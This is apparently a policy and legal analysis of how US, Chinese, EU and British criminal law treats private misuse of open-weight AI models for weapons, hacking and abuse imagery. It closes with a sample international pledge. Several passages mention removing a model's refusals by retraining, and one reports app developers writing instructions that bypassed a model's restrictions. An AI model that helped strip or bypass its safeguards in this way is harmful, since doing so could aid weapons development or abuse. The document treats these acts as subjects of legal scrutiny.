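Section 175 of the US criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. Anyone who holds an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies commits a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years. For this offence, prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned an attack. A separate statute covers chemical weapons and also applies to people who help with them "in any way".

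The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies at a later stage, punishing people who break into computers, deliberately damage them with malicious code, or attempt or conspire to do either. It contains no general offence of writing or possessing malicious code. When the United States joined the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right not to apply the treaty's offence covering hacking tools to programs designed to damage data or disrupt systems. Someone who retrains a model to write ransomware and only keeps it on a laptop has probably not broken federal hacking law.

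American courts generally convict a person of attempt only if he intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it. The step must be strong evidence that he meant to go through with the crime, so thinking or reading about it is not enough. A person is guilty of aiding someone else's crime if he takes an active step to help and intends the crime to succeed.

The publisher of a general-purpose model would rarely meet that standard. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that social media companies did not aid a terrorist attack merely by providing the terrorist group with the same services as everyone else. A publisher knows even less about its users than those companies did.

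In 1999 Congress also made it a crime to teach someone how to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute instructions, while intending the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knowing that the recipient plans one. In 2020 a federal court sentenced a soldier, Jarrett Smith, to 30 months in prison under this law for explaining online how to build bombs. Prosecutors could try to use it against someone who gives a model adapted for weapons work to a person he knows is planning an attack, but they would have to persuade a court that a model's weights are "information" about making the weapon.

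### Free speech and published code

The First Amendment limits how far American lawmakers can go beyond these crimes. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government cannot punish people for advocating crime unless they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

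The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did when run, not any idea it expressed. A government could use the same reasoning to defend a restriction on a model built for attacks.

A publisher's intent also matters. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that early ruling, that it intended to help criminals, a concession few publishers of AI models would make.

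The Supreme Court has not decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech. The case for protecting weights is weaker than for source code, because nobody can read an argument in them. But researchers study weights and build on them, and a ban on publishing them based on the subjects a model can discuss would look much more like censorship than the DVD rule did. An offence is most likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it covers only models adapted for a specified crime and requires proof that the supplier intended that crime.

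American law also limits prosecution for what people keep at home. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed a charge of possessing obscene images that did not show real children against Steven Anderegg, the Wisconsin man accused of making sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that people may keep obscene material in their own homes, but let the charges of producing the images and sending them to a boy go ahead. The government appealed. This protection does not cover images of the abuse of real children.

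### Screening orders for DNA

US law is much weaker on companies that make DNA to order, although they may be the last outsiders with a chance to notice a planned biological attack before the attacker obtains any material. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An order by President Biden then made following the guidance a condition of federal funding.

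Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal money for life-science research had to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. (ASPR is the emergency-preparedness arm of the US health department, and OSTP is the White House science office.) The framework did not apply to people who paid with their own money. Even for federally funded buyers, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in its *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this left dangerous gaps, and it wanted outside auditors to test companies with disguised orders.

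President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In May he told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) pointed out in a letter to OSTP that more than 400 days later it was still unclear whether the office had done so. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, reported in July 2026 that Congress's researchers could not determine this either. In September ASPR still said it would post a new framework once it was ready.

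Many large suppliers screen voluntarily under an industry protocol. But a supplier that skips screening to save money breaks no general federal law, and a buyer who wants to avoid questions can look for such a supplier. The United States could require screening without regulating AI models or restricting anyone's speech.

### China's early criminal liability and its rules for AI services

Chinese criminal law applies earlier, while a crime is still being prepared. Article 125 of the Criminal Law punishes people who illegally make, trade, transport or store infectious pathogens and endanger public safety, with a maximum penalty of death. Article 114 punishes people who release them. Article 22 extends liability to preparation, which it defines as preparing tools or creating conditions for a crime. Courts may reduce the sentence for preparation or impose none. Article 120-2 makes preparing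 for terrorism a separate crime, and planning an attack is enough to commit it.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, bans developing, making, acquiring or holding biological weapons, or helping anyone else get them. Private individuals may not run pathogen laboratories or experiment on pathogens, so officials can act against a home laboratory without first proving its owner's intent.

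China also criminalises supplying hacking tools. Article 285 punishes anyone who supplies programs made specifically to break into or take control of computers, if the case is serious. It also punishes anyone who supplies a program, whatever its intended purpose, knowing that the recipient will use it for such a crime. Giving a general-purpose model to a known hacker could fall under this second rule.

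China's AI rules mostly govern companies. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider that finds a customer using its service illegally must warn or restrict the customer, keep records and report the matter. These duties do not cover people who run a downloaded model at home, because they offer no service to the public and have no provider monitoring them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the safety of such services, has the same limit.

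China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, has a new article on AI, but the article does not make misusing AI an offence. It promises state support for research, training data and computing power, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The National Law Review's *CAC Issues Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law of China* (2025) notes that it also calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and security oversight. In more practical changes elsewhere in the law, network operators now face fines of up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if their failures have grave consequences, and operators of critical infrastructure face up to 10 million. The law also now covers anyone abroad who endangers China's cybersecurity, where it used to cover only foreign attacks on critical infrastructure.

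In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the danger from open-weight models. The framework warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", and that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advises developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of their training data. For open models, it recommends only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

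The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would, citing China's rules on labelling AI-generated content as an example. But they judge that Beijing currently gives more weight to development than to risk. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the government's agenda for the year includes work on a comprehensive AI law. Chinese scholars have already circulated a proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang and Yang, in translation), that would make developers, providers or users liable for misuse in specified situations.

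### The European Union's open-source exemptions

The EU's AI Act regulates people who build AI or use it professionally. It generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, or fall under the act's bans or transparency rules. The act also excuses developers of open general-purpose models from some paperwork if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

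Developers lose the paperwork exemption if a model carries "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. They must then test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. They will know of few such incidents once the weights are public.

The EU AI Act also does little about people who modify a model after its release. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity, so the EU relies on its member states' criminal laws to punish a lone attacker.

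Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material (INHOPE, *AI-Generated CSAM*, 2026). The ban extends to any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, unless its provider has added adequate safeguards. The ban also applies to people who deliberately use a system to generate such material.

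The ban does not exempt open-source systems. A company could break it by releasing an image model with weak safeguards, even without wanting anyone to make such images, so the ban could worry honest developers more than a rule about intent would. Bare weights arguably fall outside the ban, because the act treats a model as a "system" only once someone has added parts such as a user interface. Authorities enforce the ban with fines. EU negotiators agreed in June 2026 on criminal-law rules for systems designed or adapted to produce abuse imagery, but those rules still need formal adoption.

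### Britain's offence for AI image generators

Britain has written the clearest offence so far that targets an AI tool itself. Making or sharing AI-generated sexual images of children was already a crime there, but owning a model retrained to produce them was not. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says offenders sell such models to one another for large profits. It describes a web page linking to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims.

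Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating these images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The term includes programs, electronic information and services, so model weights almost certainly qualify. The maximum sentence is five years, and prosecutors do not have to show that the accused made an image.

The words "made or adapted" protect ordinary developers, because a general-purpose image model is not an illegal generator merely because some users abuse it. A person has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for long. A website that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know what a file was and removed it promptly after finding out, which gives model hosts a strong reason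 to answer complaints.

The act gives researchers less certainty. They can defend themselves by proving that they acted to prevent or detect crime. Ministers can also authorize organizations to hold such models for testing, but researchers at a charity or university may have to wait for that authorization before they can study one without risking prosecution.

The offence may not yet be in force. The act became law on April 29, 2026, but ministers decide when most of it takes effect, and in late August the official text still listed no start date for Section 72. The first batch of provisions took effect on June 29, and the law firm DWF, in its guide for police, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), expected more to follow in stages. In October the Home Office issued police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on separate offences for tools that create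 fake intimate pictures.

In November, British ministers also announced rules requiring pornography sites to compare uploads with a database of known abuse images (DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026)). The comparison works well for old images that people keep sharing, but sites need other methods to find newly generated images, which are not in the database.

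### A pathogen project under American and Chinese law

Britain's offence covers one kind of image, and the stakes are higher in a hypothetical case involving a virus. A man with some laboratory training downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and retrains it on virology papers. He uses it to plan how to make a virus spread more easily between people. He works alone and has not ordered anything. His sister sees his notes and calls the police, who seize his computer.

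In the United States, a person who has retrained an AI model but has no biological agent has not committed the completed weapons offence. A file containing a virus's genetic sequence is not an agent. Prosecutors would have to charge him with an attempt, and they would argue that retraining the model was a substantial step. The Model Penal Code, a template statute that many federal courts follow on attempts, gives them some support because it says that possessing materials specially designed for a crime can count as a substantial step.

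The defence would call the retraining mere preparation and point out that he still needed DNA, cells, equipment and months of work. The American case against Cheng Le, a New York man, was easier because he had placed an order. In 2014 he tried to buy ricin, a poison, on the dark web from a seller who was really an FBI agent. A jury convicted him of attempting to acquire it for use as a weapon, among other crimes, and he was sentenced to 16 years in prison. Prosecutors of the man with the model probably could not be confident of a conviction until he ordered DNA.

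Someone who plans a crime with a partner can be prosecuted much earlier than someone who plans it alone, because conspiracy can be complete long before anyone buys supplies. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and a chatbot doesn't count as one of them.

In China, prosecutors could charge someone with preparing to make or release a pathogen as soon as they began retraining an AI model for that purpose, because they would be preparing a tool for the crime. If they had a terrorist aim, they would have committed the separate offence of preparing for terrorism. Chinese courts seldom punish preparation alone except in grave cases, but a plan to cause an epidemic would be among the gravest.

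| What he has done | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a model about viruses, with no proof of a plan | No crime | Probably no crime |
| Retrained the model in order to make a weapon | Attempt, but open to dispute | Criminal preparation |
| Agreed on the plan with another person | Conspiracy | Joint criminal preparation |
| Ordered DNA for the virus | Attempt | Preparation or attempt |
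| Obtained the virus | Completed weapons crime | Completed pathogen crime |

In both countries, the hardest thing to prove would be his intent. The altered model shows what he trained it to do, and his saved conversations show what he asked, but a vaccine researcher might have similar files. Prosecutors would look for a list of targets, a manifesto, searches about crowded places or messages about killing people. Without any of these, he could say that he was curious, and an American jury might well acquit him. Chinese officials could still apply the Biosecurity Law if he had started experiments, but he has not. They might also argue that his design work was the kind of riskier biotechnology research that the law reserves for registered organizations.

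None of this would have mattered if his sister had stayed silent. He ran the model on his own computer and hadn't contacted any suppliers, so no company had anything to report.

### What prosecutors have actually charged

No one has been publicly charged with altering an open-weight model to make a biological or chemical weapon. Prosecutions so far have involved hacking, explosives and sexual images, and most of the suspects used commercial services.

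In late 2023, police in China arrested four people over a ransomware attack on a company in Hangzhou. It was an ordinary extortion case, with a demand for about $20,000 in cryptocurrency, but the suspects had replaced some programming skill by using ChatGPT to improve their code.

Japan has prosecuted someone under a tool offence, which punishes making a harmful tool even if it is never used. In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with little technical background, of creating a computer virus with the help of several generative AI services. He had not used the virus to attack anyone. He received a suspended three-year sentence. The same conduct would probably not be a federal crime in the United States.

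In October 2024, a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. He had used commercial 3D software with AI functions to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, and had sold some of these images. Existing law was enough to support the sentence, partly because he had also encouraged other men to commit rape.

In May 2025, a bomb exploded at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber, Guy Bartkus. Court papers say he had asked an AI chat application about explosives. American prosecutors charged Daniel Park, who had allegedly sent Bartkus large amounts of ammonium nitrate, with giving material support to terrorists. The charge was about the chemicals, and the chat records served as evidence of what the two men had been planning. Park died in custody before trial.

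China has also prosecuted developers. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit after users had sexual conversations with its characters, and sentenced one of them to four years in prison. The developers had written instructions that bypassed the underlying model's restrictions. The harm was far less serious than that of mass-casualty weapons, and few other countries would have imprisoned the developers for it.

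### Too late, or too broad

The simplest argument against new laws is that existing ones are sufficient. Hacking, fraud, murder and making weapons are already crimes, and judges can recognise that an offender used AI without a special statute. Police and prosecutors need time to learn new offences, which may go unused. When harm is spread across many small cases, as with extortion, the state can punish offenders afterwards and deter others. This argument is convincing for most cybercrime.

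This argument is much less convincing for an engineered disease, because punishment after a release doesn't help people who have already caught it, and someone who expects to die in the attack is hard to deter. Police also search and arrest more readily when the law clearly covers what a suspect is doing now, and Japan's law did not before the Tokyo sarin attack. Britain's factsheet describes a similar problem with images, where police could find a model built to produce them but have no offence to charge.

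An early offence can also be too broad, and researchers would be the first affected. OpenAI's staff did almost exactly what the man in the invented case did when they retrained gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as they could. A law against "training a model to assist with biological weapons" would cover both unless the offence depended on purpose. A law against removing a model's refusals would also cover both, along with the many people who do this for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction.

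In 2007, Germany made it a crime to prepare for hacking by producing or supplying programs whose purpose is hacking. The offence looked broad, and security researchers protested. Some took their tools offline or moved them abroad. In 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the law did not cover tools with both lawful and unlawful uses, or people who held them for legitimate testing. The ruling resolved much of the uncertainty that developers had faced for two years.

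China's draft cybercrime law, whose 68 articles the police ministry published on January 31, 2026, would go further. According to Nie's *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (2026), it would ban privacy tools based on what they do, regardless of the user's intent, and put the discovery of software flaws under state control. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) objects that the draft's offences are vague and go well beyond real crime. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* shows that the legislature had not passed the draft by June. If it does, Beijing could cite the law as proof that it takes the misuse of AI seriously, but foreign governments would find the law awkward to praise.

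A narrow offence would avoid most of these problems. It would apply to anyone who adapts or supplies a model for making a mass-casualty weapon, and it would require proof that they intended someone to make one. Britain's wording on image generators is a good start, but it is too strict to copy directly because it makes the accused prove that their purpose was innocent. That may be tolerable for abuse images, which almost nobody has a good reason to produce, but thousands of scientists have good reasons to train models on pathogens. The prosecutor should therefore have to prove criminal intent, even though some guilty people will escape conviction.

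A pledge that only repeated the existing weapons crimes would change almost nothing in the United States or China. The United States would have to change its law to make preparation by a person acting alone clearly criminal and to require every DNA supplier to screen orders. China already punishes preparation, so the useful additions there would be limits on how broadly it defines the crime and evidence that its police investigate when the intended victims are abroad.

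## What governments have promised on private misuse of AI, and what they could promise

Governments have not yet promised one another that they will close gaps like these. Since 2023 they have issued declarations on AI safety, some of which mention criminals or terrorists. But none requires all signatories to criminalize specific acts by private actors, or requires their police to respond when another government reports an attack.

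### Declarations, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed that deliberate misuse of the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Most of their remedies, such as more transparency and better safety tests, were for developers. They did not distinguish misuse by private people from misuse by states, and they made no commitment on open models.

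China had been more direct two weeks earlier. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, it called on governments to stop terrorists, "extreme forces" and international criminal groups from using AI maliciously. It also wanted developers to share AI under open-source terms, but did not explain how the two aims fit together. The initiative was one government's proposal, so it bound nobody. China left "extreme forces" undefined, so its officials could apply the term to peaceful dissidents.

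Ministers came closest to accepting obligations like those in Resolution 1540 at a meeting in Seoul in May 2024. Those from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement recognizing a severe risk from models that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They cited the resolution as relevant law, but the statement was voluntary and did not promise new criminal offences. China took part in the meeting but did not sign.

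Later summits focused on access and economic growth. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China endorsed a voluntary declaration that welcomed open-source AI as a way to spread the technology.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution that warned of malicious uses of AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-sponsored one on helping developing countries build AI skills. Neither is binding. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members counted open AI models among "digital public goods", so any government that wants to restrict them will have to explain why that description should not prevent it. The Assembly then created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its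 topics include open models, but the meetings are meant to produce a summary by the co-chairs rather than an agreement.

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention binds the states that ratify it. It deals mainly with governments' own use of AI. Each party must also address risks from private actors but may choose how, and the convention lists no crimes.

| Commitment | Private misuse | Open models | Binding? |
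|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse in general | No commitment | No |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Terrorists, "extreme forces", criminal groups | Encouraged | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons | No commitment | No |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Online abuse in general | A public good | No |
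| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Risks from private actors, by means each party chooses | No commitment | Yes, for its parties |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No specific commitment | Welcomed | No |
| US–China statements, September 2026 | "Incidents", undefined | No commitment | No |

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the discussion drifted towards trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The governments held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

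Private misuse returned to the agenda in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. During President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) describes its aim as keeping nonstate actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

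Bessent's wording suits closed models, which a company can keep away from criminals. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a protocol covering such models would have to deal with what people do with them afterward.

By September the two governments were discussing AI incidents instead. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the United States proposed that each side notify the other of incidents that could affect national security. According to the Chinese account quoted in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), President Xi told Trump at the White House on September 24 that they could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". That morning Trump had written online that he wanted to leave AI as it was, adding "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). On September 22 he had told the UN that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology.

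The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The United States and China instead issued matching statements setting up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither commitment refers to non-state actors or open models.

In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also wanted each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Two days before the next summit, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*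 (2026)). Such warnings would work for an accident at a laboratory, but a developer may never hear about a crime that someone commits with a downloaded copy of its model.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far, Bessent's remark in May is the closest they have come to a promise about private misuse.

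### Proposals for firmer duties

Some lawyers argue that states already have duties of this kind. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias wrote in 2021 that a patchwork of existing rules requires states to protect others from cyber harm, whatever technology the attacker uses. In 2024 Dias and Rashmin Sagoo made a similar case for AI, starting from existing international law, including due diligence. The advantage of this approach is that no government has to sign anything new. But states that doubt there is a general duty in cyberspace, such as Britain and the United States, are likely to doubt there is one for AI too.

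Few scholars have proposed a full AI counterpart to Resolution 1540, in which every state would have to outlaw listed private acts. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues used part of the idea in a plan modelled partly on the FATF. An international body would certify that a state regulates civilian AI properly, and other states would restrict trade with those that failed. The plan relies on national law, as Resolution 1540 does, but it mainly covers developers, and trade restrictions have little effect on software that people download for free. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI dangers, which governments could extend with detailed protocols. One of those protocols could list private acts for states to outlaw.

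For the US–China talks, the industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed "red lines", including one on use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious. They want experts from both countries to exchange testing methods and safeguards without bargaining, and they oppose a binding treaty, or even shared norms, for now. They follow Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who recommends "parallel" action, in which each government does what it already considers sensible without making its actions conditional on the other's.

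Parallel action, in which each government acts on its own, would work for much of a misuse pledge. The United States, for example, would benefit from a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders even if China did nothing. Parallel action would not work for warnings and evidence, which are useful only if the other government responds.

### The misuser's state or the publisher's?

In the hypothetical case, a person in state A used a model published in state B to attack hospitals in state C. The four parts of the due-diligence test (knowledge, capacity, seriousness and reasonable measures) give different results for A and B.

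Seriousness is easy to establish against A once patients are in danger. Capacity is usually easy to establish too, because A's police can search the attacker's home and seize his computer. If A has no cyber police, it can still pass C's request to the firm renting out the server, or ask C for help. The dispute will be about knowledge, which depends mostly on how specific C's warning was.

B's position is almost the reverse. It had the most power before the attacker chose a victim, when it could have required the publisher to test the model, and very little afterwards. Although B could not have known about this attacker, it could have known how well the model breaks into networks, because officials can test that, as they did with Kimi K3.

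The best reason to put the duty on A alone is that no other government may police A's territory. In Corfu Channel the Court asked what a state knowingly allows on its own territory, and the attacker was in A. The publisher in B gave the same file to thousands of people, most of whom used it lawfully. A's government would also have less reason to pay for its own police if it could blame B.

The case for B, a duty to check models before release, is that once the weights are public, safety depends on more than 190 states, and an attacker can work from the one with the weakest police. The duty would fall on the few states whose companies publish strong open models, and those governments can afford it. The 2001 articles on prevention support B because they require states to assess and authorize hazardous activities in advance. But the articles cover only activities that risk harm through their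 physical consequences, and a released model leads to deaths only if a criminal chooses to misuse it.

There is also a good argument that both states have a duty, because otherwise A could excuse itself by saying that B should never have allowed the release, and B could excuse itself by saying that A should have caught the attacker. The judges in *Bosnian Genocide* rejected a similar excuse.

This last view is the most convincing. Under existing law, A must act once it knows of the attack. B's duty is narrower and less certain. C would have to show that B should have foreseen grave harm from this particular model and that a reasonable measure was available. C would probably lose if the model were a general-purpose one somewhat better at hacking than its predecessors. Its claim would be much stronger if official tests had shown that a retrained copy could guide a novice through making a dangerous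 virus, and B had ignored the results.

The "publisher's state" may refer to two states. Moonshot is in Beijing, but it put Kimi K3.1 Pro on the website of Hugging Face, an American company. China could have required tests before the upload, while only the United States could order the host to take the file down.

### A sample pledge

The pledge below is an illustration that no government has proposed. Its time limits are invented, but nearly everything else comes from rules that states already use.

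| Subject | Illustrative wording | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Each government will make it a crime to develop, make, acquire or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or to prepare to do so, even alone and whatever software the person uses. | Resolution 1540, paragraph 2; Resolution 1373 for preparation |
| Computer attacks | Each government will make it a crime to break into or disrupt computers in a way that endangers life. | Budapest Convention |
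| Adapted models | Each government will make it a crime to adapt or supply an AI model, intending that someone use it for a crime listed above. | Tool offences in both cybercrime treaties; Britain's offence for image generators |
| Intervention points | Each government will require DNA suppliers to screen orders and buyers, firms renting out large amounts of computing to identify customers, and model hosts to remove adapted models once they know of them. | Resolution 1540, paragraph 3; FATF rules on checking customers; Britain's rule for hosts |
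| Incident notice | A government that learns of a specific threat to another state will warn it at once. The state where the suspect is will acknowledge a report within 24 hours and describe its response within seven days. | Corfu Channel; the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents; UN cyber norm (c) |
| Investigation | Each government will investigate detailed reports. If it does not extradite a suspect, it will send the reported crime to its prosecutors. | Terrorist Financing Convention |
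| Legal assistance | Each government will preserve and share electronic evidence. It will refuse requests meant to punish a person's opinions, religion or ethnic origin. | Budapest Convention; Terrorist Financing Convention |
| Weaker states | Governments with the means will provide training and equipment to those without, which will have longer to comply. | Resolution 1540, paragraph 7; FATF rules for the least developed countries |
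| Research | Nobody commits a crime under this pledge by publishing, studying or altering a general-purpose model without intending that someone commit a listed crime. | Exceptions in both cybercrime treaties |
| Release | This pledge does not affect a government's duties concerning a model's release. | Resolution 1540, paragraph 5, which protects other treaties |

The United States and China would find most of this familiar. Both voted for the two Council resolutions, and both are parties to the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the Terrorist Financing Convention. China is not a party to the Budapest Convention, but it has signed the UN cybercrime treaty, which contains nearly the same offences.

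The list of crimes is short to avoid the disputes over definitions that followed Resolution 1373. It includes attacks only if they endanger life, and leaves ordinary fraud to existing treaties. Omitting sexual abuse imagery is harder to defend, since it is already widespread and the Budapest Convention has an article on it. But the United States accepted that article's coverage of realistic and simulated images only as far as its constitution allows. Adding the offence would probably delay a first agreement.

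The sample is stricter than its templates in two places. The Terrorist Financing Convention allows a state to refuse a politically motivated request, while the sample requires it to refuse. Resolution 1540 does not list the materials that states are to control, whereas the sample names the businesses that governments must regulate. The sample would still need technical annexes, for example to define a "large amount" of computing, and governments would have to update them as models improve.

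### A statement, a treaty or a Council resolution

Two governments can agree on a joint statement within weeks. The United States and China have used statements before to make promises about crime by private actors. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would respond to each other's requests to investigate cybercrime, collect electronic evidence and reduce malicious activity from their territory. That wording covers much of the cooperation described in the sample, though it depends on each country's laws. In December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control fentanyl-like drugs as a class, and China did so in May 2019.

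The fentanyl promise also shows how such deals fail. Chinese suppliers shifted towards selling the ingredients, which the new controls did not cover. In August 2022 Beijing suspended talks on drug enforcement because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. The talks did not resume until late 2023, but the Chinese drug law stayed in force throughout. Legislation can therefore remain in force when a dispute stops police cooperation, which is a good reason for the two governments to deliver legislation first.

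If the misuser's state is a third country, a bilateral statement has no effect on it. A treaty could include many more states, and a party injured by a breach could take countermeasures or, if the text allowed it, go to court. But the governments most willing to shelter criminals can decline to join. US ratification would normally require two-thirds of the Senate, where opinion on talking to China does not follow party lines. In interviews with Semafor, Democrat Andy Kim and Republican James Lankford were open to a dialogue, while Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China could be trusted and feared theft of intellectual property.

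A Chapter VII resolution would bind A, B and C at once, but because of the veto its text would contain only what Washington, Beijing and Moscow could all accept. After adoption, a permanent member accused of sheltering an attacker could veto sanctions against itself or an ally. If the resolution had no end date, one permanent member could also keep it in force against the wishes of everyone else, which is a serious problem when the technology changes every few months.

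A bilateral statement is the most realistic first step, with matching national laws and an invitation to other states to join. The Security Council could usefully add a much more limited text confirming that Resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit making these weapons with AI's help. That text would create no new crime, so it should be easier to defend against the charge that fifteen governments are legislating for the world, though Russia could still veto it.

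### Objections

Critics of a criminal-law approach can argue that punishment comes too late once an epidemic has started. The sample partly addresses this with crimes of preparation and with screening, which could stop a plan when the person behind it orders DNA. It does nothing about someone who works alone, buys from a careless supplier and tells no one. A pledge about users does not settle whether it is acceptable to publish models that could help such a person cause mass deaths, so governments would need to decide that before release.

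The pledge could also excuse reckless publishers. A government could let its companies release anything, point to its strict criminal code and tell the victims to complain to the misuser's state. Under the clause on release, this argument would not be a legal defence, but it would still be politically tempting. Governments would find a pledge appealing partly because it leaves their companies alone. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use the talks to press China on open models, and American policy has encouraged such models since July 2025. A misuse pledge fits this advice, so its critics have a reason to demand pre-release testing as a separate commitment.

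Governments might also use the pledge for repression, as some did with Resolution 1373. China's phrase from September, "misuse and abuse of AI", is as vague as that resolution's "terrorist acts". A closed list of crimes leaves less room for repression, and the compulsory refusal would keep foreign evidence out of political trials when the other government takes it seriously. Repressive governments can write bad laws without a pledge, but they could gain respectability from one. Other signatories should therefore be free to say publicly that a law goes beyond the list.

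States sometimes find criminals useful, as Russia's handling of the REvil gang suggests. A pledge will not change the mind of a government that wants deniable attacks on its rivals. The clause on investigation would only make that government's choice more visible, because the government would have to prosecute a crime the victim reported or explain why it had not.

This problem is much worse for hacking than for biology. A government can tell a ransomware gang to spare domestic targets, but it cannot direct a virus away from its own population. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that small groups or individuals could gain biological abilities once limited to advanced state laboratories, and that neither China nor the United States would benefit. Promises about biological weapons are therefore more believable, and negotiators could start with those.

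### What each side would gain and give up

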